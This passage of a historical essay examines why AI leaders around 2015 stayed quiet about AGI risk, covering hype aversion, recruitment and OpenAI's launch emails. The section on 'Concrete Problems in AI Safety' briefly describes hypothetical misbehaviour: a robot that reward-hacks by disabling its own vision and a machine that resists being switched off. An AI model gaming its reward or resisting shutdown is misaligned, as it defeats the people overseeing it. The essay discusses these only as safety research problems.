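Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which a person examines unwelcome arguments less closely than welcome ones. Some writers suspect that it was common in the field. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* expresses surprise that AI researchers had begun to claim that superintelligent AI was impossible, and cites a major 2016 Stanford report on AI in 2030, which Etzioni co-authored. It is odd for a field to celebrate its rapid progress but deny that its original goal is achievable as soon as someone calls that goal dangerous.

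The 2016 survey gives only limited support to this suspicion. Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when respondents expected human-level AI, although researchers protecting their life's work might be expected to give later dates the more they had invested in it. Where respondents had gone to university mattered far more. Those who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Something other than the evidence was shaping these forecasts, but it doesn't look like career interest. It is harder to rule out a motive that everyone in the field shared, such as enjoying the work or wanting to think well of it.

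Someone who had a motive to avoid believing in the danger, and so never came to believe in it, was not being dishonest by saying little about it. Bengio, for example, was not concealing a fear in 2015, because he didn't yet feel one. But "he didn't believe it" only partly explains why a person never became worried. A sceptic like Scott changes his mind when the results change, while someone who has avoided thinking about the danger may need a reason to consider it again. Pride, company loyalty or fear of ridicule could have kept one person quiet about his worries and kept another from becoming worried at all, and neither would have left behind an alarmed email.

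## The view that they feared hype and ridicule

Hype aversion is a reluctance to make or encourage dramatic claims about AI, hopeful or fearful, because they may discredit the field. Anyone who warned about AGI was also claiming that it was possible, and perhaps near, and such claims had embarrassed the field for sixty years. Hype aversion could therefore have silenced researchers who took the danger seriously as well as those who were merely unsure.

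### The AI winters

In 1955 four scientists proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. *Possible explanations for the slow progress of AI research* (2019) quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, although Minsky said the reporter had misquoted him. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined the Dartmouth proposal and four other famous predictions and statements about AI, and concluded that experts were generally overconfident.

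Funders eventually checked the results. By 1966, the American government had spent about $20 million on automatic translation. That year, an official committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding soon stopped. In 1973 James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and most British universities lost their AI funding. Around the same time, the US Defense Department's research agency cancelled a speech-recognition grant worth $3 million a year. Researchers call such periods, when disappointed expectations reduce funding and interest, AI winters.

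A second winter began in the late 1980s. Companies had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and found them costly to maintain and prone to errors in unusual cases. The market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and the Defense Department cut its spending on AI again.

Some of the industry's leading researchers had lived through this. Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, a year before Lighthill's report, and LeCun finished his in Paris in 1987. Both spent much of the following decades on neural networks, which most of their colleagues then considered a dead end. John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* in 2005 that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term artificial intelligence "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers".

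LeCun publicly blamed hype for the AI winters. In October 2013, weeks before Facebook announced his appointment, a start-up called Vicarious claimed that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. LeCun replied online that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. In *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, a February 2015 interview in IEEE Spectrum, he said his least favorite description of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) was that it works just like the brain, because this made it sound like magic and led people to make false claims. He said the winters happened because people had promised what they couldn't deliver. Slashdot's *Facebook AI Director Discusses Deep Learning, Hype, and the Singularity* noted that he also discussed what he disliked about the Singularity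 movement, whose members expect runaway machine intelligence to transform human life.

### From a remark to a headline

Suppose the head of a laboratory tells an audience that AGI may arrive within his lifetime and may be dangerous. A newspaper reports this beside a picture of the Terminator. Other researchers, who read the article but didn't hear the talk, decide that he has lost his judgement or wants attention. Ten years later machines still can't hold a conversation, and people who funded research because of such talk feel misled. They cut budgets across the field, including those of researchers who never mentioned AGI. Because one person's remark could reduce everyone's funding, colleagues had a reason to disapprove of it even if they privately agreed.

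Michael Jordan, a Berkeley professor and leading machine-learning researcher, described part of this sequence, although he was discussing big data rather than AGI. In *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, Gomes (2014) asked him about misinformation on deep learning and related subjects. Jordan said that the "neurons" in these systems had little in common with real ones. He complained that data analysts rarely attached error bars to their predictions, and he expected a backlash within a few years if companies kept promising too much.

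The headline upset Jordan. On 23 October a member of a mailing list at the University of California, Santa Barbara, recommended the interview as being about the "delusions of big data". Seven minutes later Domagoj (2014), in *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan*, replied with a passage from a blog post in which Jordan protested that he did not think big data was a delusion and considered it "a transformative topic". In response to Jordan's complaint, the interviewer said that he had recorded the conversation and that Jordan had approved everything except the headline and the introduction. Jordan had warned against hype and checked his own words before publication, yet colleagues still passed around an opinion he didn't hold. Anyone in industry who followed the episode had good reason to be careful when discussing AGI risk, which was much easier to sensationalize.

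The day after that exchange, Musk compared AI to summoning a demon, which gave them another example. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, published an essay in November 2014 telling people to relax. He blamed the alarm on well-known people who worked in technology but not in AI, and thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. Bengio told *Popular Science* early in 2015 that journalists and some scientists were spreading a fear out of all proportion to reality, and that he would be baffled to see a machine with a mouse's intelligence soon. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI, including Musk and Hawking. Its president argued that such talk could frighten politicians and the public into withdrawing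 support for research.

Even Musk therefore had something to lose from ridicule, but he could easily withstand it. In January 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. A researcher whose career depended on what other researchers thought of his papers had more to lose.

But the last step in the sequence, the loss of funding, did not happen in these years. AI was well funded throughout the period in which Musk, Hawking and Gates were issuing warnings, and much of the money came from companies that were already earning a return on speech recognition and advertising. The earlier winters came after funders lost patience with researchers who promised useful machines and failed to deliver them. Nobody lost a grant in 1973 for saying that AI might be dangerous. A warning could do similar damage only if funders heard it as a promise that very powerful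 machines were close. Leaders may still have feared another winter, since people often prepare for the last disaster, but the earlier winters were a better reason to avoid promising too much than to avoid talking about risk.

### The reputation of the term AGI

A separate problem with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" was its association with the Singularity movement, which LeCun disliked. In the early 2000s Legg suggested the phrase to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was looking for a title for a collection of essays on machines with broad abilities. (The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, but few people had noticed.) A small community adopted it, and some of its members also belonged to the Singularity movement.

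Legg told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe". When he and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, he said, they still met an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences. In 2023 he told TIME that he used to raise AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they would react, and that many people had found such talk "completely bonkers". Hinton and Bengio had thought his forecast for AGI "pretty crazy".

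These are one person's memories, told after events had made him look far-sighted, and founders like to recall that nobody believed in them. A journalist's article that SPE republished provides some support. It describes Hassabis on stage in San Francisco in August 2010, starting a sentence about different approaches to building something and then pausing before he said "AGI". The journalist thought he paused because he realised he was stating a momentous ambition aloud. That is a guess about his thoughts, and Hassabis was speaking at the Singularity Summit, where the audience was about as friendly to the idea as any in the world.

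Altman's account is better supporting evidence because it describes ridicule from inside the industry in the mid-2010s. In a 2023 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, he said that people thought OpenAI's founders were insane when they announced their plans at the end of 2015. He also recalled that an eminent scientist at a large industrial lab privately messaged reporters to say that the new group wasn't very good and that it was ridiculous to talk about AGI. Altman did not name the scientist, and he had the same motive as Legg to exaggerate. If the story is accurate, though, a senior person in industry was trying to discredit others for talking about AGI.

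The stigma was never complete. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, Ng recalls helping to organise a workshop on building human-level AI at NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, nearly seventeen years earlier, in the same decade as Legg's "lunatic fringe". Respectable researchers could evidently discuss the goal if they used its older name and treated it as a distant scientific challenge.

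Legg spoke very openly about AI risk when his audience was receptive. In June 2011 he answered written questions on the subject for the forum LessWrong, where many readers already took it seriously, and called AI his number one risk for the century. The Edge essay he signed with Hassabis and Suleyman four years later, for a general audience, mentions only "subtle" questions. Fear of ridicule would produce this difference, but Google had bought DeepMind in the meantime, so his new employer could also explain it.

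### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The best-documented case of researchers choosing their words to avoid hype is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), which set out a research agenda for preventing accidents in machine learning. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's in-house deep-learning group. Their co-authors were John Schulman of OpenAI, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford.

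They define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers give a system the wrong objective, are careless about how it learns, or make some other mistake in building it. They sort accidents by where the design went wrong, and use an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate each problem:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and nobody told it to care about vases.
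- **Reward hacking.** Rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should ask before throwing away something that may belong to somebody, but it can't ask about every sweet wrapper.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot may try out new ways of mopping, but it must not learn by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

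"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats all this as engineering. To prevent side effects, for example, it considers penalising a robot according to how much the room has changed from its original state. It notes that the robot would then try to prevent every change, including changes made by people. A better version would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't safe when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

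Amodei and colleagues explained this approach in their introduction. Public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives, but they thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to needless and imprecise speculation. Olah (2016) began the accompanying post on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, by saying that AI was likely to be overwhelmingly useful and beneficial. He called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

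The main parts of the argument for AGI risk are still there, but the examples are set in an office. The robot that blinds itself has the same fault as Russell's dirt-collecting vacuum cleaner. Where Bostrom worries about machines that acquire power, Amodei and colleagues discuss penalising a robot for getting into positions where it could easily do harm, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. They also mention in passing the problem of a machine that stops people from switching it off. Krakovna (2016) recognised the connection in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, which she wrote for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation she had co-founded. She said the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term safety.

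At least one of the six, Christiano, had thought about the extreme scenarios. He had been writing publicly for some time about how to control machines far more capable than people, so in his case the modest framing was a choice about presentation and not a lack of interest in superintelligence. Amodei and Olah later confirmed part of this in a conversation among the founders of Anthropic, the AI company they helped start, which published it in December 2024. They recalled approaching about twenty researchers at Google Brain to win support for publishing. The founders now thought that some of the listed problems had not held up well, and valued the work more for having built agreement that the subject was real. They were speaking eight years later and may have made the plan sound neater than it was, but if colleagues needed so much persuading before an article about a cleaning robot could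 appear, they were clearly nervous about the topic.

The press coverage suggests that the approach worked. MIT Technology Review reported that some experts believed speculation about superintelligent software was harming the field, and presented the agenda as Google's attempt at a middle way. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* also described the five problems soberly, as minor now but likely to become more important. But it opened with DeepMind's recent work with Oxford on "a kill switch for rogue AI systems". That work was a mathematical paper on how to interrupt a learning program without teaching it to avoid interruptions, although the paper itself used the phrase "big red button".

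None of the six ran a company in 2016, so this is evidence about the attitudes of researchers more than those of chief executives. It also shows that people who were wary of hype didn't have to stay silent. Amodei and colleagues wanted more people to work on safety, and they got more attention for it by leaving out the most frightening part of the subject.

### Whether hopeful claims were equally rare

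Several leaders spoke openly about the promise of AGI. If they kept quiet about its dangers because dramatic claims might discredit the field, they should have been just as reluctant to talk about its promise.

DeepMind advertised its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Hassabis and his co-founders moderated this sweeping claim with the cautious timetable in their Edge essay, but in the same essay they announced that "the 'AI Winter' is over and the spring has begun". They also repeated Norvig's joke that people used to complain that AI was a failure and now complained that it was a success. People who were seriously worried about causing another winter would probably not have declared the last one finished or chosen that slogan. Fear of hype may have affected DeepMind's timetable, but it can't explain why the company was so much vaguer about the danger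 than about the goal.

Facebook and Google were no more modest. Zuckerberg told *Fast Company* in November 2015 that one of his goals for the next five to ten years was to get better than human level at the primary human senses, in which he included "general cognition". In 2012 Page personally recruited Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the Singularity, as a director of engineering at Google, which suggests that Page was not afraid of associating the company with wild claims about AI.

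LeCun does much better on this test. He attacked Vicarious for claiming too much, objected to comparisons with the brain that would have made his own work sound more impressive, and said in the 2015 interview that Kurzweil had contributed nothing to the science of AI. He disliked both hopeful and fearful exaggeration, and he kept saying so after he joined a company that might have profited from it.

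In DeepMind's defense, expressing fear about AGI may have been riskier than expressing hope. Colleagues who heard that AGI would cure diseases might roll their eyes, but those who heard that it might kill everyone could also feel accused of doing something wrong, as the people who called the Puerto Rico research agenda "anti-AI" apparently did. A founder might decide that he could survive one kind of ridicule but not both. This is plausible, but it describes a fear of offending colleagues rather than a fear of hype, and the two would call for different remedies. More cautious forecasts would calm people worried about another AI winter but do little for researchers who resented any suggestion that their work was dangerous.

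### "Hype" as another word for "false"

Someone who dismissed talk of AGI risk as hype in 2015 could have meant that such claims were untrue, or that making them in public would do harm. Only the second meaning gives a person who believes the claims a reason to keep quiet.

Brooks clearly meant the first, and LeCun mostly did too. Both also thought that exaggeration hurt the field, but this made them speak about AGI risk more often and more forcefully. Someone worried about a false alarm has good reason to contradict it, so fear of hype explains the public dismissals better than it explains the silences.

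Amodei and colleagues differ in that they say researchers can have a more useful discussion without the extreme scenarios, but never say that those scenarios are false. A reader can accept this whether or not they think superintelligence is a real danger, and at least Christiano thought it was. Among the leading figures at the companies, Legg comes closest to fitting the view, because he was frank on LessWrong and much gentler in the Edge essay. No document from the time records him giving fear of ridicule as the reason.

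## The view that employers, investors and recruitment kept them quiet

By the time Legg softened his public tone about AI risk, he and his co-founders worked for Google. A leader in that position might believe in the danger and not mind ridicule, yet keep quiet because speaking out would harm the company. It could alienate his employer, the investors the company needed, and the researchers it hoped to hire.

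### Who could punish a speaker

A large company can delay a researcher's promotion, refuse to approve a publication, give computing resources to another team or fire the researcher. Norvig, Hinton, LeCun, Ng, Horvitz and, from 2014, DeepMind's founders all worked for companies that other people controlled. But Zuckerberg held most of the votes at Facebook, and Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin together held most of the votes at Google. Nobody could have fired Zuckerberg or Page for talking about extinction, so fear of an employer can't explain what they said or didn't say.

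Investors could refuse to fund a start-up or sell their shares in a large company, and customers could buy from somebody else. This pressure should have been strongest on companies that sold AI to cautious businesses. It is hard to see the same pressure on DeepMind before the sale, because its founders had no reason to hide the subject from Musk and Tallinn, early investors who were both worried about AGI. At the public companies, the subject hardly seems to have come up. American companies must tell shareholders about significant risks to their business, and *Wired* reported in 2019 that Microsoft had begun to warn them about the ethical risks of AI in August 2018 and Google's parent, Alphabet, about six months later. Those warnings were about damage to the company's reputation rather than a catastrophe.

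There were very few researchers, and they could punish a company by working for a competitor. Altman, proposing a new laboratory to Musk in May 2015, thought they could get "many of the top ~50" people in the field. According to an email Brockman sent in February 2016, Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founders about $1.25 million a year and was paying $800,000 to another researcher he wanted to hire. Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, and Brockman thought it still wasn't getting anyone good.

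Job candidates who thought talk of AGI risk was silly, or who took it as an accusation, would find a company less attractive if its leader talked that way. This could give even a leader who didn't mind ridicule a reason to keep quiet. It could also give one to Page and Zuckerberg, who had no boss but competed with other companies for the same candidates.

### OpenAI's launch emails

OpenAI's founders left the fullest known record of leaders deciding how to present an AGI laboratory to the public. Many of their emails became exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*. Field summarised them in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* for the technology site The Verge as the court released them.

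In private, the founders treated AGI as dangerous from the start. Altman opened his first email on the project by saying that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In October 2015 he suggested that he and Musk be the first members of a "Safety Board", which would act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. An email of 20 November, which OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, sets out a firmer plan. The laboratory's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

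Two days later, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement, saying he didn't "want to pull any punches" and would be comfortable with a stronger message. But he thought it was "mostly important that our messaging appeals to the research community", or at least to the part of it they wanted to hire. He hoped OpenAI could enter the field as a neutral group and turn the discussion towards humanity winning rather than any one company.

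Brockman doesn't say what a stronger message would have contained. It might have been a warning about AGI or criticism of Google. But he was clear about whose reaction mattered most. He wasn't asking to conceal anything, and he was apparently willing to publish something more alarming if Musk wanted it.

Musk replied within two hours that the post should appeal more to the general public, because it would be valuable to have people "root for us to succeed". He suggested a longer, more technical version for recruits. He also thought the planned $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and they should announce $1 billion instead. He promised to cover any shortfall.

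Musk and Altman were discussing names during the same days. According to Field, Musk first proposed "Freemind", to suggest the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". When Altman mentioned the mathematician Alan Turing, Musk liked the idea of something related to Turing "that doesn't sound too ominous". He wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because it sounded too much like replacing humans. In front of an audience at MIT a year earlier, he had compared AI to summoning a demon, but he worried that the name of his own product would frighten people.

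The same exchange shows Musk hesitating over whether to acknowledge his part in the project. He wrote that he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement", which would come as "a shocker to many". He reasoned that if he really believed this might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". His belief that AI was dangerous was already famous, so he may have expected people to call him a hypocrite for building it. Or he may have been thinking of Tesla's shareholders, since he also said that the laboratory might take some of his time away from Tesla and SpaceX. Field's summary doesn't make clear which of these explains his reluctance.

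By 8 December, three days before the launch, Musk was thinking mainly about recruits. He told Altman that the opening summary was very important because the press would mostly quote it, and that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He wasn't sure that Brockman understood this, which was a little unfair, since Brockman had said much the same in November, when Musk wanted to write for the public.

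### The announcement of December 2015

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself to the world on 11 December. The founders had discussed several of the same subjects in private, which makes it possible to compare the wording:

| Subject | In private, October to December 2015 | In the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Perhaps "the biggest near-term existential threat" (Musk) | Human-level AI could "damage society if built or used incorrectly" |
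| Releasing technology | The board must consent if it might endanger humanity | Researchers "strongly encouraged to publish" |
| DeepMind | "One-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" (Musk) | No mention |
| Pay | "Low compared to what others will offer" (Musk's and Altman's drafts) | No mention; "the work is difficult" |
| Money | A plan for $100 million, which Musk thought sounded hopeless | Funders "have committed $1 billion" |

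The announcement was milder than the emails, but it did mention danger. The founders wrote that it was as hard to imagine how much harm human-level AI could do as how much good. This was plainer than anything in the Future of Life Institute's open letter or DeepMind's Edge essay, neither of which describes what might go wrong. The founders didn't mention extinction or that their own board might have to stop a release.

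The announcement on OpenAI's site no longer includes the word "safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which the Future of Life Institute posted on the day of the announcement, reproduces the text with the statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". OpenAI's page now ends the phrase at "as possible", which makes the founders seem less cautious in public than they were. The drafts that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December don't contain "safely" either. Musk wrote of spreading the technology "as broadly as possible", and Altman kept the phrase. Somebody added "safely" in the three days before the announcement, so the editing didn't only remove signs of concern.

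The change in the line about pay is easier to interpret. In their drafts, both men admitted that OpenAI would pay less than its competitors. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day, and that its people were cornering OpenAI's recruits at that week's NIPS conference (now called NeurIPS). He asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later wrote that the founding team had been offered $175,000 each, and that he and his colleagues added $100,000 the day after the launch. In return, they asked everyone for a personal promise to ignore counteroffers.

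Altman was repeating what he had heard. Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at DeepMind at the time, called most of what the emails say about the company "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said he and his colleagues were simply scientists trying to understand intelligence and do good with it. Whatever DeepMind did, OpenAI's founders believed they might lose their whole team over a weekend, and they had written the announcement for that team and others like it.

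Recruitment may have most clearly affected what OpenAI said about DeepMind. Musk was more afraid of DeepMind than of AI in general. On 22 February 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". But many of the people he hoped to hire worked at Google or had friends there, and Brockman wanted to appear neutral and collaborate widely. OpenAI could not have done so while accusing a respected laboratory of seeking to rule the world.

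In February 2015, Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI's announcement ten months later, which named him as co-chair, contained nothing nearly so strong. His private emails make it unlikely that he had stopped worrying. But Brockman and Sutskever signed the announcement, and an organisation's first statement has to suit people who disagree with each other. Altman and Musk weren't keeping their fears secret, since they went on talking about the danger in interviews. On launch day, they told the journalist Steven Levy that the best protection against the misuse of AI was for as many people as possible to have it. The gentler wording was therefore limited to one document, written for a particular audience.

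### The exchange of 2 January 2016

The interviews annoyed Hassabis. On the morning of 2 January 2016, he emailed Musk with the subject line "congrats on the falcon 9". SpaceX had just landed the first stage of a Falcon 9 rocket after a launch to orbit. Hassabis called the landing an amazing achievement and wished Musk's family a happy new year.

He then turned to OpenAI, writing that he had seen Musk, Altman and others "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI", which means publishing a program's code so that anyone can use and alter it. He presumed Musk realised that this was not a "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He wrote that there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, a Slate Star Codex blog essay from the previous month, said there were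 other important considerations, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman six minutes later. Sutskever answered within the hour. He explained that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes enormously more capable in a very short time. His summary of its argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a hard takeoff happens.
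2. Suppose also that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one.
3. If OpenAI has published everything, an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware can easily build the unsafe kind.
4. That system then goes through the hard takeoff.

Sutskever didn't dispute this, and wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

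The sender of the first email was unknown to the public for some time. Transcripts that circulated in 2024 had his name blacked out. The thread became Exhibit 516 at the trial, and a list of the exhibits, *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026), identifies the message as coming from Hassabis. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that publishes executives' emails from court records, gives the full text, signed "Demis". (The list of exhibits has Hassabis writing of the "AI problem", but the transcripts have "safety problem".)

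In March 2024, OpenAI had quoted Sutskever's reply to show that Musk knew the company would not always publish its work (OpenAI, 2024). The quotation in the body of the post ends just before the remark about recruitment. That remark weakens OpenAI's defence a little, because it suggests the founders valued openness partly as a way to attract staff.

Hassabis's email almost rules out the possibility that he said little because he didn't believe in the risk. A year after the mild Edge essay, he told a friend and former investor that a competitor's policy could endanger the world. He had commercial reasons to dislike OpenAI, which had hired Sutskever away from Google and was competing with DeepMind for other researchers. But he made a technical argument about safety, in private, to a man who already agreed that AI was dangerous, which would be an odd approach if he only wanted to protect his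 business. He doesn't explain in the email why he was so much milder in public, so the email is not evidence that Google or recruitment held him back.

There is direct evidence that Sutskever had a commercial motive. He wrote at the time that recruitment was a reason for OpenAI's public policy on sharing research, a question he agreed might matter for safety. Other companies had also learned that openness helped them recruit, because researchers wanted to publish. LeCun had made open research a principle of Facebook's laboratory, and Apple, which was known for secrecy, announced in December 2016 that its AI researchers could publish too.

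Here, however, recruitment affected the sharing of research. Sutskever didn't propose denying that AI was dangerous. OpenAI also began to disclose its reservation about openness fairly soon. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer to a *Wired* fact checker saying that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share "a potentially dangerous technology" immediately. Musk approved it. Brockman probably wouldn't have offered that sentence to a magazine three months after the launch if recruits had to believe that OpenAI would always be open.

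### Google and Facebook

The lawsuit was about OpenAI, so the exhibits come mostly from OpenAI, Musk and Microsoft. They can't show whether Google or Facebook ever told researchers not to discuss AGI risk. Such an instruction would probably be in a manager's email or a publicity department's guidelines, which neither company had to hand over. It might also never have been written down, or never given, since staff usually know what will irritate their employer.

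One exhibit does show people at Google paying attention to how the public talked about AI. In May 2016, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him. According to *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, they seemed to be afraid that OpenAI would "build a public narrative that it's wrong to have any closed-source AI". Brockman planned to reassure them that OpenAI had no objection to keeping things proprietary and might earn revenue one day. The exchange isn't about AGI risk, but it shows that Google would contact a laboratory of a few dozen people over what it might say.

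A clearer example of caution about reputation comes from September 2017, just after the period. Google had won a contract for Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department used AI to analyse video from drones. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who was then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, discussed with colleagues how to announce the contract. In an email, parts of which the *New York Times* published in May 2018, she advised them to avoid "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". She wrote that weaponised AI was perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field and would be "red meat to the media" looking for ways to damage Google. She told the newspaper that she personally opposed weaponising AI.

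Li's email was about weapons and a real contract, not AGI, but it shows a senior scientist at Google advising silence on an AI subject because of what journalists would do with it. Concern for an employer's reputation can keep people quiet without any threat or order, as Li thought of the company's image herself. The email also shows that the subject became awkward once Google had a contract to protect. This helps to explain why Norvig, Hinton and Hassabis were free to sign a public letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, when Google was not known to be working on anything like them.

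Google kept quiet about Maven, but employees found out about the contract. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against it, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. An executive who remembered this might have concluded that staff could punish a company for hiding a danger as well as for talking about one.

The best-documented instructions to researchers at Google came later still. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had that year begun an extra review of research on "sensitive topics", and that a manager had told researchers working on one article to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The topics Reuters listed included bias, China and self-driving cars, but not AGI. A similar review in 2015 would be strong evidence for the commercial explanation, but the 2020 start date suggests that Google didn't have one then.

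Several people at Google also spoke more freely in those years than a gag order would have allowed. Hinton had been at Google for over two years when the *New Yorker* printed his gloomy remarks to Bostrom. Legg sat on a panel about the intelligence explosion, although behind closed doors. Google published Olah's post about AI accidents on its own research blog. Hinton later said that he left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company, which suggests that he did consider it while he was there. People can hold back out of loyalty or good manners without being told to.

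At Facebook, there was less concern to suppress, because Zuckerberg and LeCun both thought the fears were mistaken and said so repeatedly. Reluctance to contradict the chief executive and the head of the laboratory in public might have kept some junior researchers who disagreed quiet, but it can't explain what Zuckerberg and LeCun said themselves.

### Whether alarm was bad for business

The main objection to the commercial explanation is that Musk and Altman were the most outspoken about the risk, and it did them no obvious harm. Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat fourteen months before OpenAI's launch. OpenAI's backers nevertheless included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, investor Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud-computing business and the large Indian technology company Infosys (Fortune, 2015). Sutskever left Google to run the research, and Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman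 called the best person on Google's in-house AI team, joined him in early 2016.

Musk was also frank with a supplier. In April 2016 he asked Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer. He described the laboratory as a non-profit that aimed to build AGI safely, and said he hoped it was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions". Huang promised OpenAI one of the first units, and according to Field, a photograph presented at the trial appears to show him delivering it in person.

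Alarm about AGI may even have helped OpenAI recruit. It paid less than Google, so it had to give people another reason to join, and the idea that AGI would be dangerous in the wrong hands gave them a moral one. On launch day, Altman told Musk, his main donor, that the team was saying things like "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Given his audience, Altman may have made the mood sound better than it was. Musk made a similar moral appeal when he congratulated the new staff that afternoon, telling them that they were hopelessly outgunned but had "right" on their side.

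The funding supports this objection less than it seems to. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, a small fraction of the $1 billion it announced. Musk had promised to make up any shortfall, so the announced figure rested largely on the wealth of one man who was already alarmed about AGI. Altman had also hoped for money from Gates, who shared Musk's fears, and expected none from Zuckerberg because Facebook had its own laboratory. Neither is on the list of donors. The funding shows that people who feared AGI would pay for a laboratory to make it safer, but it is weaker evidence of how ordinary shareholders or corporate customers would have reacted to a warning from Google.

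Musk and Altman also had unusually little to lose commercially by warning about AGI. Musk's customers bought cars and rocket launches, and his fear of superintelligence would not have driven them away. OpenAI had no products. If Schmidt had given the same warnings, he would have been talking about Google's most promising technology to the people he wanted to use it.

OpenAI's success is most relevant to the claim about recruitment, but Brockman's remark about the "subset we want to hire" limits what it proves. OpenAI launched with nine founding researchers and engineers and had 52 employees in 2016, according to its tax return for that year. A message that appealed to one researcher in twenty could attract enough people to fill a laboratory of that size, even if it annoyed most of the others. Google and Facebook were hiring on a much larger scale, and already employed hundreds of people who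 hadn't joined to prevent a catastrophe. The same message might have put off more of their potential recruits than it attracted.

Even at OpenAI, where belief in the danger was part of the attraction, the founders adjusted how they talked about it. They wanted a name that wasn't ominous and an announcement that researchers would like, and they kept their harshest opinions of DeepMind private. They still said publicly that human-level AI could do immense damage. OpenAI was a small laboratory and hired Sutskever the same week it said this, so DeepMind could probably have included a similar sentence in its Edge essay without losing its staff.

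## The view that they feared regulation

On this view, AI leaders who wanted freedom to do research or sell the results avoided talk of catastrophe so that governments would leave them alone. If the head of a laboratory said that his work might one day kill everyone, politicians could reasonably ask why it was legal. Lawmakers who knew little about the technology might then write rules in a hurry, and restrict medical software or speech recognition as much as anything resembling AGI.

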